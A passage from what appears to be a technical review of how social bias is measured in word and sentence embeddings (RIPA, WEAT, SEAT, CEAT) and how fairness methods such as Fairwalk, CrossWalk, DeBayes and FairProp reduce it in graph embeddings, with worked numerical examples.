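Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant because the p-value is 0 in each case. But there are only two ways to assign two words to two sides, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5, and chance alone would produce a 0 half the time. Published tests usually have eight or more words on each side, and Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychological studies. Using existing lists prevents deliberate manipulation, but a list can still be unrepresentative by accident, as Sutton and colleagues found with the first names in the career test.

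### RIPA

As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair of words x and y, such as "she" and "he", it is

RIPA(w) = w · b, where b = (x − y) / |x − y|

With several pairs, b is the same kind of line as the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but RIPA keeps the original length of w instead of scaling it to 1. If word2vec fits its data perfectly, then

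RIPA(w) = c · log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ]

where P(w | x) is the share of x's neighbours that are w, and c is the same for every word w. In the invented corpus, the logarithm is 0 for "teacher", so RIPA correctly treats the word as neutral, however long the vector for "he" is.

The formula also gives the value that RIPA should have, so Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to check whether training word2vec on Wikipedia exaggerates the associations in the text.

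| Words | Average strength of gender association in the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 other words, such as "ballpark" | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training nearly doubled the association for stereotyped words and left ordinary words unchanged. The association of "nurse" with women rose from 0.190 in the text to 1.047 in the vectors, while that of "doctor", which also leaned female in this corpus, fell from 0.135 to 0.059. This is probably because vectors also reflect indirect similarity. "Nurse" shares many neighbours with other words that occur near "she", and when a few hundred numbers represent the whole table of counts, such words end up closer together than their own counts imply. The values for the text depend on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues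 had to estimate, but an error in these would change all three groups of words in much the same proportion, so it would not explain why only two of them grew.

RIPA can help with debiasing, which requires a list of words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues' list omits "godfather" but includes "wolf cub". Ethayarajh and colleagues computed one direction from definitional pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and another from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife". They debiased only words with a larger RIPA along the stereotyped direction than along the definitional one. This preserved 94.9% of the strong appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones, while the older list preserved 16.5% and 80.0%.

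RIPA suits word2vec best. In GloVe, its value also depends on the learned offsets, and no comparable formula exists for models such as BERT. RIPA also has no significance test, because one cannot tell from the vectors alone how many co-occurrences an association is based on.

### Bias in shuffled text

Word frequency affects cosines in practice as well as in theory. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) scored every word in a vocabulary by its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. In pretrained GloVe vectors, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned strongly male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male.

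To test whether frequent words really occur in more male contexts, the team randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. They did this five times, trained new vectors on each version and averaged the scores. Shuffling removes any association between "nurse" and "she", so a sound measure should find no pattern. Yet the male lean still grew with frequency in both word2vec and GloVe, and was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

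Frequent words probably lie closer to "he" than to "she" because vectors reflect how frequent a word is, and male words are more frequent than female ones. The Wikipedia text contained "he" 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Brunet and colleagues had found a related weakness in WEAT, whose results depend disproportionately on articles containing rare test words.

The team compared these scores with a measure based only on counts:

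bias(w) = PMI(w, female words) − PMI(w, male words) = log [ P(w | female words) / P(w | male words) ]

For one pair of words, this is the same logarithm that RIPA approximates. It showed a slight male bias at all frequencies, but no clear trend in either the original or the shuffled text. In the invented corpus, deleting half of the pairs with "he" at random would leave about 5 pairs of "nurse" and "he" out of 45. That share is still one ninth, and the bias of "nurse" stays at 1.50.

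Bias measures based on cosines change with word frequency. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. The deletions do not change which words tend to occur near "he", but in GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" looked more male than "wrestler". In fastText, every group of words came to lean female. word2vec was the most robust, with changes only among frequent words. The team found similar shifts in associations with "African" and "European" and with "rich" and "poor". In shuffled text, similarity depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings, so better tuning is unlikely to solve the problem.

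Counting also has drawbacks, since PMI is noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations through related words. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match, although this is hard for long lists.

### Black names on Twitter

Word frequency can also produce a result that looks like a finding about society. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a mixture of tweets from all areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how much closer White names were to pleasant words than Black names were, and compared the result with five measures of racial animus. The table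 gives standardised regression coefficients, where 0 means no relationship.

| Measure of animus | No controls | Controls for poverty, education, population and region | Control for the share of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Stated preference for White people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
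| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. A researcher who looked only at the first two rows, with the usual controls, could have published WEAT as a way to map prejudice. The negative coefficients in the other three rows should have raised doubts, because they mean areas with more bias in their tweets had less resentment and less segregation.

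Van Loon and colleagues' explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones. Since vectors of similarly frequent words lie close together, rare names end up nearer to negative words. Black names are rare on Twitter where few Black people live, so WEAT finds the most "bias" there. The last column does not rule out other information about prejudice in the tweets. With 214 areas, a weak relationship could go undetected, and the coefficient for segregation is as large as with the ordinary controls. For the other four measures, though, most or much of the relationship disappears.

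### From scores to the behaviour of systems

Even an accurate measure of the vectors might not predict what a system built on them will do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this on hundreds of trained models. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and used two methods to make them more or less biased. One removed up to 5% of the training text, such as sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper". The other moved selected words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. After each change, they calculated WEAT, trained an application on the vectors and measured its errors for different groups.

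The applications were an English program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and programs that detect hate speech in English and Spanish. For hate speech, the researchers compared precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the program flags) between groups. A difference in recall is called an equal opportunity gap. In Spanish, they also tested for bias against migrants.

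| Application | Relationship between WEAT and the gaps |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Moderate positive correlation with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech against women and men, English | None overall; for recall, positive with one method of changing the vectors and negative with the other |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | No positive correlation; negative for precision with fastText |
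| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | None overall; positive or negative in a few conditions |

The training method affected bias in ways that WEAT did not predict. Before any changes, the English hate speech detector with fastText had 10 points higher precision for posts aimed at men than for posts aimed at women, while with word2vec, trained on the same tweets, it had 4 points lower precision for posts aimed at men.

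The pronoun program is the exception, probably because WEAT and the task involve the same kind of words. Moving "she" closer to careers directly helps a program link "she" to "the CEO". A hate speech detector, however, relies on insults and threats, whose positions in the embedding WEAT does not measure. Zhao and colleagues had also roughly halved the gap in a pronoun program by debiasing its vectors. One of their methods was hard debiasing, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out because they expected it to change WEAT without changing the application.

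One objection to this kind of study is that it compares two different measures, so a low correlation may be due to the measures and not to the models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure before and after adapting language models to a task, and found that bias can carry over. The correlation also seems to depend on how the model is adapted. According to the overview in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), studies have found weak correlations after fine-tuning (further training on developers' own data) and stronger ones when developers only give the model instructions. This is plausible, since instructions don't change the model's internal numbers.

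These replies make it more likely that bias in a model affects its decisions, but they do not show that a particular score predicts how. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from the earlier studies that intrinsic tests are not enough to predict biased outputs. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that an intrinsic score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that intrinsic bias correlates with accuracy in models that connect images with text, but this does not show that it predicts biased decisions, because a model can perform well overall and still treat groups differently.

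### From words to sentences: SEAT and CEAT

WEAT needs one vector per word, but BERT and similar models give a word a different vector in every sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore inserted the words into simple sentences, such as "This is Katie" and "There is love", and applied the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) and ran it on seven models. The table shows effect sizes for four of them. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

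| Association tested with sentences | Averaged GloVe vectors | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European American names with pleasant, African American names with unpleasant | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues advise against concluding that the newer models are much less biased, even though they seem to be, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that there is none. When the team used single words in place of sentences, the effect for people's preference for flowers over insects was only 0.22 in BERT and −0.03 in ELMo. Since the test barely detected this preference, its failure to find racial bias is weak evidence that there is none.

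Some results were also inconsistent. One test compares mathematics with art, and another compares science with art, so the two should give similar results. For BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14, and for GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggest that the test sentences may not be as neutral as they look, or that the cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in these models. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* avoided the cosine by having BERT fill in a blank and comparing the probabilities of different words, which gave more consistent results.

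Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the artificial sentences with real ones. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws a random sentence from Reddit comments for every word in the test, takes the word's vector in that sentence and calculates the WEAT effect size. It repeats this 10,000 times and combines the results with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to pool trials whose true effects may differ:

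combined effect = sum over i of vᵢ dᵢ / sum over i of vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) explains that the weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of the variance within that sample and the variance between samples. Suppose two samples have effects of 1.2 and 0.2 and within-sample variances of 0.1 and 0.3, and the variance between samples is 0.1. The weights are 1 / 0.2 = 5 and 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so the combined effect is (5 × 1.2 + 2.5 × 0.2) / 7.5 = 0.87, compared with a plain average of 0.70.

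Guo and Caliskan found a significant bias in every test and every model. ELMo had the most bias overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2, and the largest effects concerned people in more than one minority group, such as African American women. The spread of the 10,000 effects shows how much a bias depends on context. The significance is less informative, because with so many samples even a negligible effect can be significant. If the total variance of each sample is 0.25, the standard error of the combined effect is √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.005, and an effect of only 0.02 would be highly significant. Sampling more sentences also doesn't make a short list of names more representative.

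ELMo scored as the most biased model on CEAT, although SEAT had found no significant bias in it on names or careers. In *Mind Your Bias* (2022), CEAT effect sizes were as high as 1.43 for ELMo but close to zero for BLOOM, a large multilingual model. These scores don't show whether BLOOM is less biased or cosine similarity works badly on its vectors.

### Two questions about the same stereotypes

Two tests can disagree because they cover different stereotypes. To rule this out, Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested language models in two ways on the same stereotypes, which they took from a survey of LGBTQ+ people. The first score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence about, say, straight people, and the ideal is 50. In the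 second test, the model is given "Sarah is pansexual" and must judge whether "Sarah lacks moral fiber" follows. Such conclusions never follow, so the researchers counted how often the model rated the conclusion more likely for the minority identity than for the majority one.

They tested nine models before and after further training on news or tweets about the community, which was meant to reduce bias. For the large, case-sensitive version of BERT, training on news lowered the first score from 70.7 to 58.5, apparently reducing bias, but the second score rose from 63.2 to 79.5.

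Felkner and colleagues tried eight formulas for turning a model's judgements into a score. Across the BERT and RoBERTa models, none shared more than a third of its variation with the first test (the highest r² was 0.328). Only 5 of the 28 pairs of formulas had an r² above 0.5 with each other, and in two of those pairs the formulas were almost the same.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the team fine-tuned each model on the second task only once. The models are also small and date from 2018 and 2019, so the numbers may not apply to current models. But a developer who relied on the first test alone would have believed that the training on news had worked.

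### Mostly gender

Most of this evidence concerns gender. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI that came out over ten years from four leading conference series and publishers. Many of the papers covered more than one kind of bias.

| Kind of bias | Papers | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
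| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.0% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |

Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only women and men. Researchers often explained that data with gender labels were easy to get, and some expected their methods to work for other groups too. The review covers AI systems in general and screened only the first 250 search results from two of its four sources. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for these limits to explain.

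Gender bias is also unusually easy to test for in vectors, because English has matched pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". These pairs define a direction, and researchers can balance them for frequency. Race and age have few such pairs, so researchers use names, which are often rare and differ in frequency between groups. The results on Black names in tweets suggest that a test that works for gender may fail for race.

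Ghosh and Wilson also found that 155 of the 189 papers (82%) never defined bias, offering at most examples or a formula. Without a definition, disagreement between tests is hard to settle, because a low correlation between two tests is a problem only if both are supposed to measure the same thing.

### What a test on vectors is still good for

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to judge models but still consider it a good way to describe texts. When researchers study texts, the association is itself the finding, whether or not any system acts on it. The frequency problem is still serious for this use, because historians and social scientists compare texts in which word frequencies differ.

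Garg and colleagues, for example, found that the average bias of occupations moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s. If words for women also became more frequent in books then, frequency alone could explain some of the change. Their measure used distances instead of cosines, but Valentini and colleagues found the same kind of distortion with distances. The trend may well be real, since it follows women's share of the jobs. A historian could check by calculating the PMI measure for each decade, or by shuffling each decade's text. If the trend persists in the shuffled text, it is an effect of frequency.

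The tests can at most serve as a first screening for harm. Felkner and colleagues point out that a developer choosing among many models cannot build and test a complete application with each one, so a quick test has some value. A large effect is a reason to look more closely at how the model treats the group concerned, but that check is still needed when the effect is small. A lower score after debiasing does not show that the application has become fairer. Showing that requires measuring the application's errors for each group, on text like the text it will handle.

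## Bias in embeddings of social networks, 2019–2026

Each vector in a social network embedding represents a person, so a gender association in it is about that person rather than about a word such as "nurse". A vector that encodes gender or race therefore reveals something about an individual, and a platform that uses it to suggest friends or show job advertisements may treat people differently as a result.

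### Why deleting the column does not help

Suppose a platform deletes the gender column from its data, but each member has ten friends, eight of whom share the member's gender. Guessing that a member has the same gender as one randomly chosen friend is right 80% of the time. With three friends, guessing the majority gender is right for 112 of the 120 possible selections, or 93%. An embedding gives friends similar vectors, so a classifier trained on the members who state their gender can guess the gender of those who don't.

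Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness*, found that in about 90% of the neighbourhoods in Cora, a network of scientific papers that cite each other, all neighbours belonged to the same group. Because Cora links papers, this figure is weak evidence of how segregated people are. Chen and colleagues propose that a member's own group should be no more common among its neighbours than the largest other group. Guessing the most common group would then be right at most half the time. Their method adds and removes links until the neighbourhoods meet such a standard. Removing links can also discard information a system needs. If two women are friends because they are both engineers, deleting their link removes evidence about their work as well as their gender.

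### Fairwalk

*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) changes the random walks from which node2vec learns its vectors, without altering the network's links. An ordinary walk moves to each neighbour of the current node with equal probability. Fairwalk first picks one of the groups present among the neighbours, each with equal probability, and then picks a random neighbour from that group. For a member with eight neighbours from her own group and two from the other, this raises the probability of moving to the other group from 20% to 50%.

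| | Ordinary walk | Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to a given neighbour in her own group | 0.10 | 0.0625 |
| Moving to a given neighbour in the other group | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Crossing to the other group | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If everyone had neighbours of both genders and the groups were equally large, a Fairwalk step would be equally likely to end at a woman or a man. The pointwise mutual information of woman with woman, which is 0.47 for one ordinary step, would fall to log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. In real networks, many members have no neighbours from another group, so Fairwalk does not change their steps.

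Rahman and colleagues tested the method on friendship recommendations for 82,607 Instagram users in Los Angeles and 53,902 in London. They took each user's gender and race from Face++, a program that predicts them from profile pictures, so its mistakes affect both the method and the evaluation. They trained a classifier on pairs of user vectors to predict whether two users were friends. The classifier then scored each user's 100 most similar non-friends, and the system recommended the top-scoring fifth of all these candidates.

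The Fairwalk paper calculated the share of possible pairs that the system recommended for every combination of groups, such as women recommended to men. Compared with node2vec, Fairwalk lowered the variance of these shares by 61% for gender and 68% for race in Los Angeles, and by 91% for gender and 61% for race in London. The typical difference between groups fell less, because variance is a squared measure. A 61% reduction in variance is a 38% reduction in the standard deviation.

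Another of their measures compares each group's average share of the recommendations with an equal split, which is one third each for three races. The recommendation shares below are calculated from the values they report for Los Angeles.

| Race, as guessed by Face++ | Share of users | Share of node2vec's recommendations | Share of Fairwalk's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 72.2% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
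| African | 21.9% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| Asian | 5.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% |

node2vec's recommendations matched the make-up of the user base almost exactly. The measure counts this as bias only because its standard is equal thirds. By the standard of proportional representation, node2vec had almost no bias here and Fairwalk introduced some. These averages do not show who was recommended to whom, however, and Fairwalk did make recommendations across groups more common. Rahman and colleagues mention that a user could also tune Fairwalk to preserve the real proportions.

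The Fairwalk paper measures the loss in accuracy by hiding a fifth of the friendships and checking how many the recommendations recover. Fairwalk always recovered fewer than node2vec, especially when it balanced race. The paper plots this loss without giving exact numbers and presents it partly as a success, since a system that departs from homophily will miss friendships that homophily produced.

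*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) compares Fairwalk with DeepWalk, which uses ordinary random walks, on a different task, predicting a label for each member of the network. Fairwalk's predictive performance was 1.8 to 14.8 points lower than DeepWalk's on five of seven datasets and 6 to 8 points higher on the other two.

### CrossWalk

Fairwalk has no effect on a walk until the walk reaches someone with neighbours in another group. Khajehnejad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small group in which only one member has outside contacts. A walk that starts elsewhere in the group may take a long time to reach that member.

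CrossWalk first runs short ordinary walks from every member v and records m(v), the share of visits that fall on members of other groups. Members near a group's boundary have a high m. It then sets new weights for the steps from v. With w(v, u) as the original strength of the link, these are

own group: (1 − α) · w(v, u) m(u)^p / sum over v's neighbours z in the same group of w(v, z) m(z)^p

another group c: (α / R) · w(v, u) m(u)^p / sum over v's neighbours z in c of w(v, z) m(z)^p

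where R is the number of other groups among v's neighbours. The parameter α is the probability of leaving the group when the current member has neighbours both inside and outside it, and p controls how strongly the walk prefers neighbours near the boundary.

If a member's four neighbours all belong to her own group and have equally strong links to her, Fairwalk moves to each with probability 0.25, like an ordinary walk. CrossWalk instead chooses among them with probability proportional to m^p, where m is higher for neighbours nearer the boundary with other groups. If one neighbour has m = 0.3 and the others have m = 0.1, CrossWalk moves to the first with probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 when p = 1, and 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75 when p = 2. Its walks therefore reach other groups sooner, and skip-gram gives members of different groups more similar vectors.

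For a member with eight neighbours from her own group and two from the other, α = 0.5 gives the same crossing probability as Fairwalk. With α = 0.1, the walk would cross less often than an ordinary walk, so α must be at least as large as the share of neighbours outside her group. A fixed α also prevents the walk from leaving a member's own group too often. If she has neighbours in her own group and four other groups, Fairwalk stays in her group with probability 0.2, while CrossWalk stays with probability 1 − α.

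One test was to choose 40 people from whom a piece of news would spread to all groups equally. The program chose people whose vectors lay at the centres of clusters, and a simulation then spread the news along the original links. On a network of 3,560 Twitter users divided into neutrals, liberals and conservatives, the share of people reached differed more between groups with Fairwalk than with DeepWalk. CrossWalk made the shares more equal and reached more people overall. CrossWalk also reduced inequality more than Fairwalk when predicting links and, on a Facebook network of students, when predicting each student's college.

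Khajehnejad and colleagues call CrossWalk's loss of accuracy slight, based on charts. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, CrossWalk scored 2.0 to 8.5 points lower than DeepWalk on five datasets and higher on two. The largest loss was on Pokec-z, a sample of a Slovak social network, where DeepWalk scored 66.4 and CrossWalk 58.0.

### The representation bias score

More balanced walks do not guarantee that the vectors leak less. Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, proposed what has become a standard way to check, the representation bias score. An auditor trains a classifier on the vectors of 80% of the members and tests it on the rest. For each group s, the auditor calculates the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random member of s a higher score for belonging to s than it gives a random outsider. The score is the average over all groups, weighted by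 size:

RB = sum over s of (|V_s| / |V|) · AUC_s

Here |V_s| is the number of members in group s and |V| is the total. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives three women the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for being female, and three men 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The woman scores higher than the man in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

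Accuracy is harder to interpret than AUC. In a network that is 72% white, a classifier that labels everyone white has an accuracy of 72% and an AUC of 0.5. But an average AUC weighted by group size can hide how well the vectors reveal membership in a small group. If three groups make up 72%, 22% and 6% of members and have AUCs of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95, the weighted average is only 0.57, even though the vectors identify the smallest group almost perfectly. Auditors should therefore also report the AUC for each group.

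How well a sensitive attribute can be inferred from node vectors also depends on the classifier, so Buyl and De Bie used both a linear and a nonlinear one. *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2020) adds links between groups and then runs the same kind of test.

Fairwalk did poorly on this audit. In a network of people and the films they had rated, its embeddings leaked more about gender than node2vec's did. In a network of computer scientists who had written papers together, Fairwalk did not significantly change how much the embeddings leaked about continent, perhaps because many of the scientists had co-authors from only one continent.

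### Filters that users can combine

In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) considered how each user could choose which attributes a system ignores, for example with a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". Training a separate embedding for every combination of attributes is impractical, because even ten attributes have 1,024 combinations.

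Their method trains one filter for each attribute, a small neural network that takes a member's vector and returns a new one. If a member selects a set S of attributes, the system averages the outputs of the corresponding filters:

filtered vector of u = (1 / |S|) · sum over k in S of f_k(vector of u)

The filters learn by adversarial training, with one adversary for each attribute. Each training step selects each attribute with probability one half, so that the filters learn to work in combination. If they were trained separately, the age filter might leave gender in its output, and averaging that output with the gender filter's would bring gender back.

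Bose and Hamilton tested the method on a million film ratings by 6,040 people. After training, they froze the vectors and trained new classifiers to predict the attributes.

| | No filters | Filters for all three attributes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, AUC | 0.712 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| Age group, F1 score | 0.412 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation, F1 score | 0.146 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| Typical error of predicted ratings, in stars | 0.865 | 1.01 | |

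For age and occupation, guessing means always naming the most common group. The filters also greatly reduced the average difference between the ratings the system predicted for women and for men. Bose and Hamilton report that the filters increased error by roughly 10%, but their figures for films show a 17% increase.

One study of Reddit treated commenting in each of ten randomly chosen communities as a sensitive attribute. It left a tenth of the combinations of these attributes out of training, and the filters worked almost as well on them as on the rest, with a difference of 0.025 in AUC.

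An embedding that hides an attribute from a classifier must also be useful. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021) points out that random vectors would hide the attribute too, and that adversarial training usually makes vectors less useful. Buttons that let users hide an attribute could also create new inequalities. Bose and Hamilton note that women might press them more often than men, and so get most of the less accurate recommendations.

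### DeBayes

DeBayes, the method that Buyl and De Bie introduced along with their score, needs no adversary. It builds on Conditional Network Embedding, which predicts a link between two members from a prior probability and the distance between their vectors. The prior contains simple facts about the network, such as how many links each member has, so the vectors only have to account for what the prior doesn't explain.

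DeBayes trains with a prior that contains the number of links each member has to each group defined by the sensitive attribute. To make predictions, it replaces this prior with a neutral one that contains only each member's total number of links.

Suppose there are equally many liberal and conservative political blogs, and that each blog links to 20% of the blogs on its own side and 2% of those on the other, or 11% overall. In terms of odds,

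odds of a link = prior odds × factor from the vectors

| | Same side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of links | 20% | 2% |
| Average factor needed with a neutral prior of 11% | 2.02 | 0.17 |
| Average factor needed with a prior that contains the political side | 1 | 1 |

With the neutral prior, training has to place blogs from the same side close together to reach factors of 2.02 and 0.17, so the vectors reveal the blogs' politics. With the biased prior, the vectors don't need to encode politics and can represent other things, such as a shared interest in tax policy. If this interest gives two blogs a factor of 3, combining that factor with the neutral prior gives a link probability of 27%, whichever sides they are on.

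On the film network, both the linear and the nonlinear classifier predicted gender, age and occupation from DeBayes embeddings only about as well as guessing. On the co-author network, DeBayes made the linear classifier less accurate, but the nonlinear one could still identify continents well. Buyl and De Bie describe the loss in link-prediction accuracy as limited. In the same tests, Bose and Hamilton's filters removed the attributes about as well but made link predictions much less accurate.

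With both methods, gender was almost impossible to predict from the vectors, yet the predicted links still differed more by gender than random predictions would. For DeBayes, one possible reason is that the neutral prior assumes the number of links does not depend on the group. If men rate more films than women, this prior will predict more links for men, whatever the vectors contain. DeBayes also needs groups with clear boundaries, since an attribute such as exact age would require a separate count for every value.

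### How averaging over neighbours widens a gap

Most research after 2020 concerns graph neural networks. These networks average over each node's neighbours, which makes group membership easier to detect and can widen the gap in decisions between groups.

Suppose a lender has a score for each person in two equally large groups. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 52 in group A and 48 in group B. The lender approves everybody above 50. Now replace each person's score with the average score of ten friends, eight of them from that person's own group. The last row of the table repeats the averaging, assuming that a person's friends have no other friends in common.

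| | Mean, A | Mean, B | Standard deviation within a group | Approved, A | Approved, B | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 52.0 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| After one averaging | 51.2 | 48.8 | 3.2 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| After two averagings | 50.7 | 49.3 | 1.4 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The difference between the means shrinks from 4 points to 1.4, but the variation within each group shrinks much faster. The groups overlap less, so the same threshold separates them more sharply.

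Averaging doesn't always widen the gap. If half of everyone's friends came from each group, one averaging would bring both means to 50 and eliminate the gap. If each person has ten friends, one averaging widens the gap only when more than about 66% of those friends are from the person's own group.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, describe repeated averaging between neighbours in terms of heat spreading through a material. Differences between close neighbours even out quickly, while differences between large, weakly connected regions last longest. When people link mostly within their own group, the groups form such regions, and repeated averaging can leave little except the difference between them. The proposed remedy adds a term that makes this difference fade faster. They note that the shape of a network can amplify or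 reduce bias, and that nobody has yet reconciled the two effects.

### FairGNN and NIFTY

Filters and priors require data on people's groups, but many users don't state theirs. *Say No to the Discrimination* (2020) introduced FairGNN for networks in which only a few members state their group. One network learns from these members to estimate everyone else's group. The main GNN then learns its task while an adversary learns to predict the known or estimated groups from the GNN's vectors.

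Errors in estimating group membership matter less if they are random. If the estimates are right for a random 80% of each of two equally large groups, a difference d between the true groups appears as 0.6d between the estimated ones, so removing the estimated difference also removes the true one. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because the estimates rely on the same links as the vectors. A woman whose friends are mostly men may be labelled a man, and training could then equalise the estimated groups while leaving a gap between actual women and men.

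*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) introduces NIFTY, a method that uses no adversary. NIFTY copies the network, changes the sensitive attribute in the copy, for example from female to male, and slightly alters other attributes and links. Training penalises any difference between a member's vectors in the original and the copy. The paper proves an upper limit on how much changing a two-valued sensitive attribute can affect the vectors. It also shows that if the change doesn't affect the vectors, it doesn't affect a classifier that uses them.

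This protects people from direct use of the gender column, but much less from what can be inferred from their links. A woman's copy has "male" in the gender column but still has mostly female friends. In the lending example, the average of the friends' scores does not depend on the gender column, so changing the column would leave every vector the same and the 30-point gap would remain.

How much accuracy each method loses depends on how much weight the developer gives to the fairness term. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) object in *FairProp* that finding a good weight takes extensive tuning, and that adversarial training is also unstable. NIFTY should lose little accuracy when links already reveal most of what the column contains, but in that case it also achieves little.

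### FairProp

Kariotakis and Konar started from the decisions and asked which properties of the vectors limit the parity gap. For a system that chooses between two labels, they proved that

gap in average predicted probability ≤ (L / √2) · ( |W| δ + 2 · max over groups k of √tr(W C_k Wᵀ) )

where W contains the weights of the final layer and |W| is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The largest distance between two groups' mean vectors is δ, and C_k describes the spread of the vectors within group k. L limits how steeply the probabilities can change, and is 1/2 for the usual softmax function. The formula holds for any number of groups.

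Spread matters because the function that turns scores into probabilities is curved. Suppose everybody in group A has a score of 2, while half of group B has 0 and half has 4. Both groups average 2, but the logistic function, which is the two-label case of softmax, gives group A a probability of 0.88 and group B an average of 0.74. If a system predicts a number directly, without a curved function, spread has no effect. The limit on the gap between the groups' average predictions is then |W| δ, so equal means guarantee a gap of zero.

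FairProp makes the means equal by shifting every vector:

new vector = old vector + mean of all vectors − mean of the member's group

FairProp builds on APPNP, a GNN that first calculates a vector from each member's own attributes and then repeatedly mixes it with the neighbours' vectors. After every round of mixing, FairProp shifts the vectors so that the groups have equal means. A single shift at the end would also equalise the means, but it would ignore the links. Shifting in every round makes linked members' vectors as similar as possible while keeping the group means equal. The shifts take little computing time compared with the mixing. Developers can also allow a small difference between the means, or penalise the spread within groups.

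| Dataset | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | Parity gap, APPNP | Parity gap, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9% | 80.8% | 3.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Recidivism | 67.1% | 66.8% | 18.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Pokec-z | 67.6% | 67.2% | 5.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Pokec-n | 67.7% | 67.3% | 6.6 points | 0.2 points |

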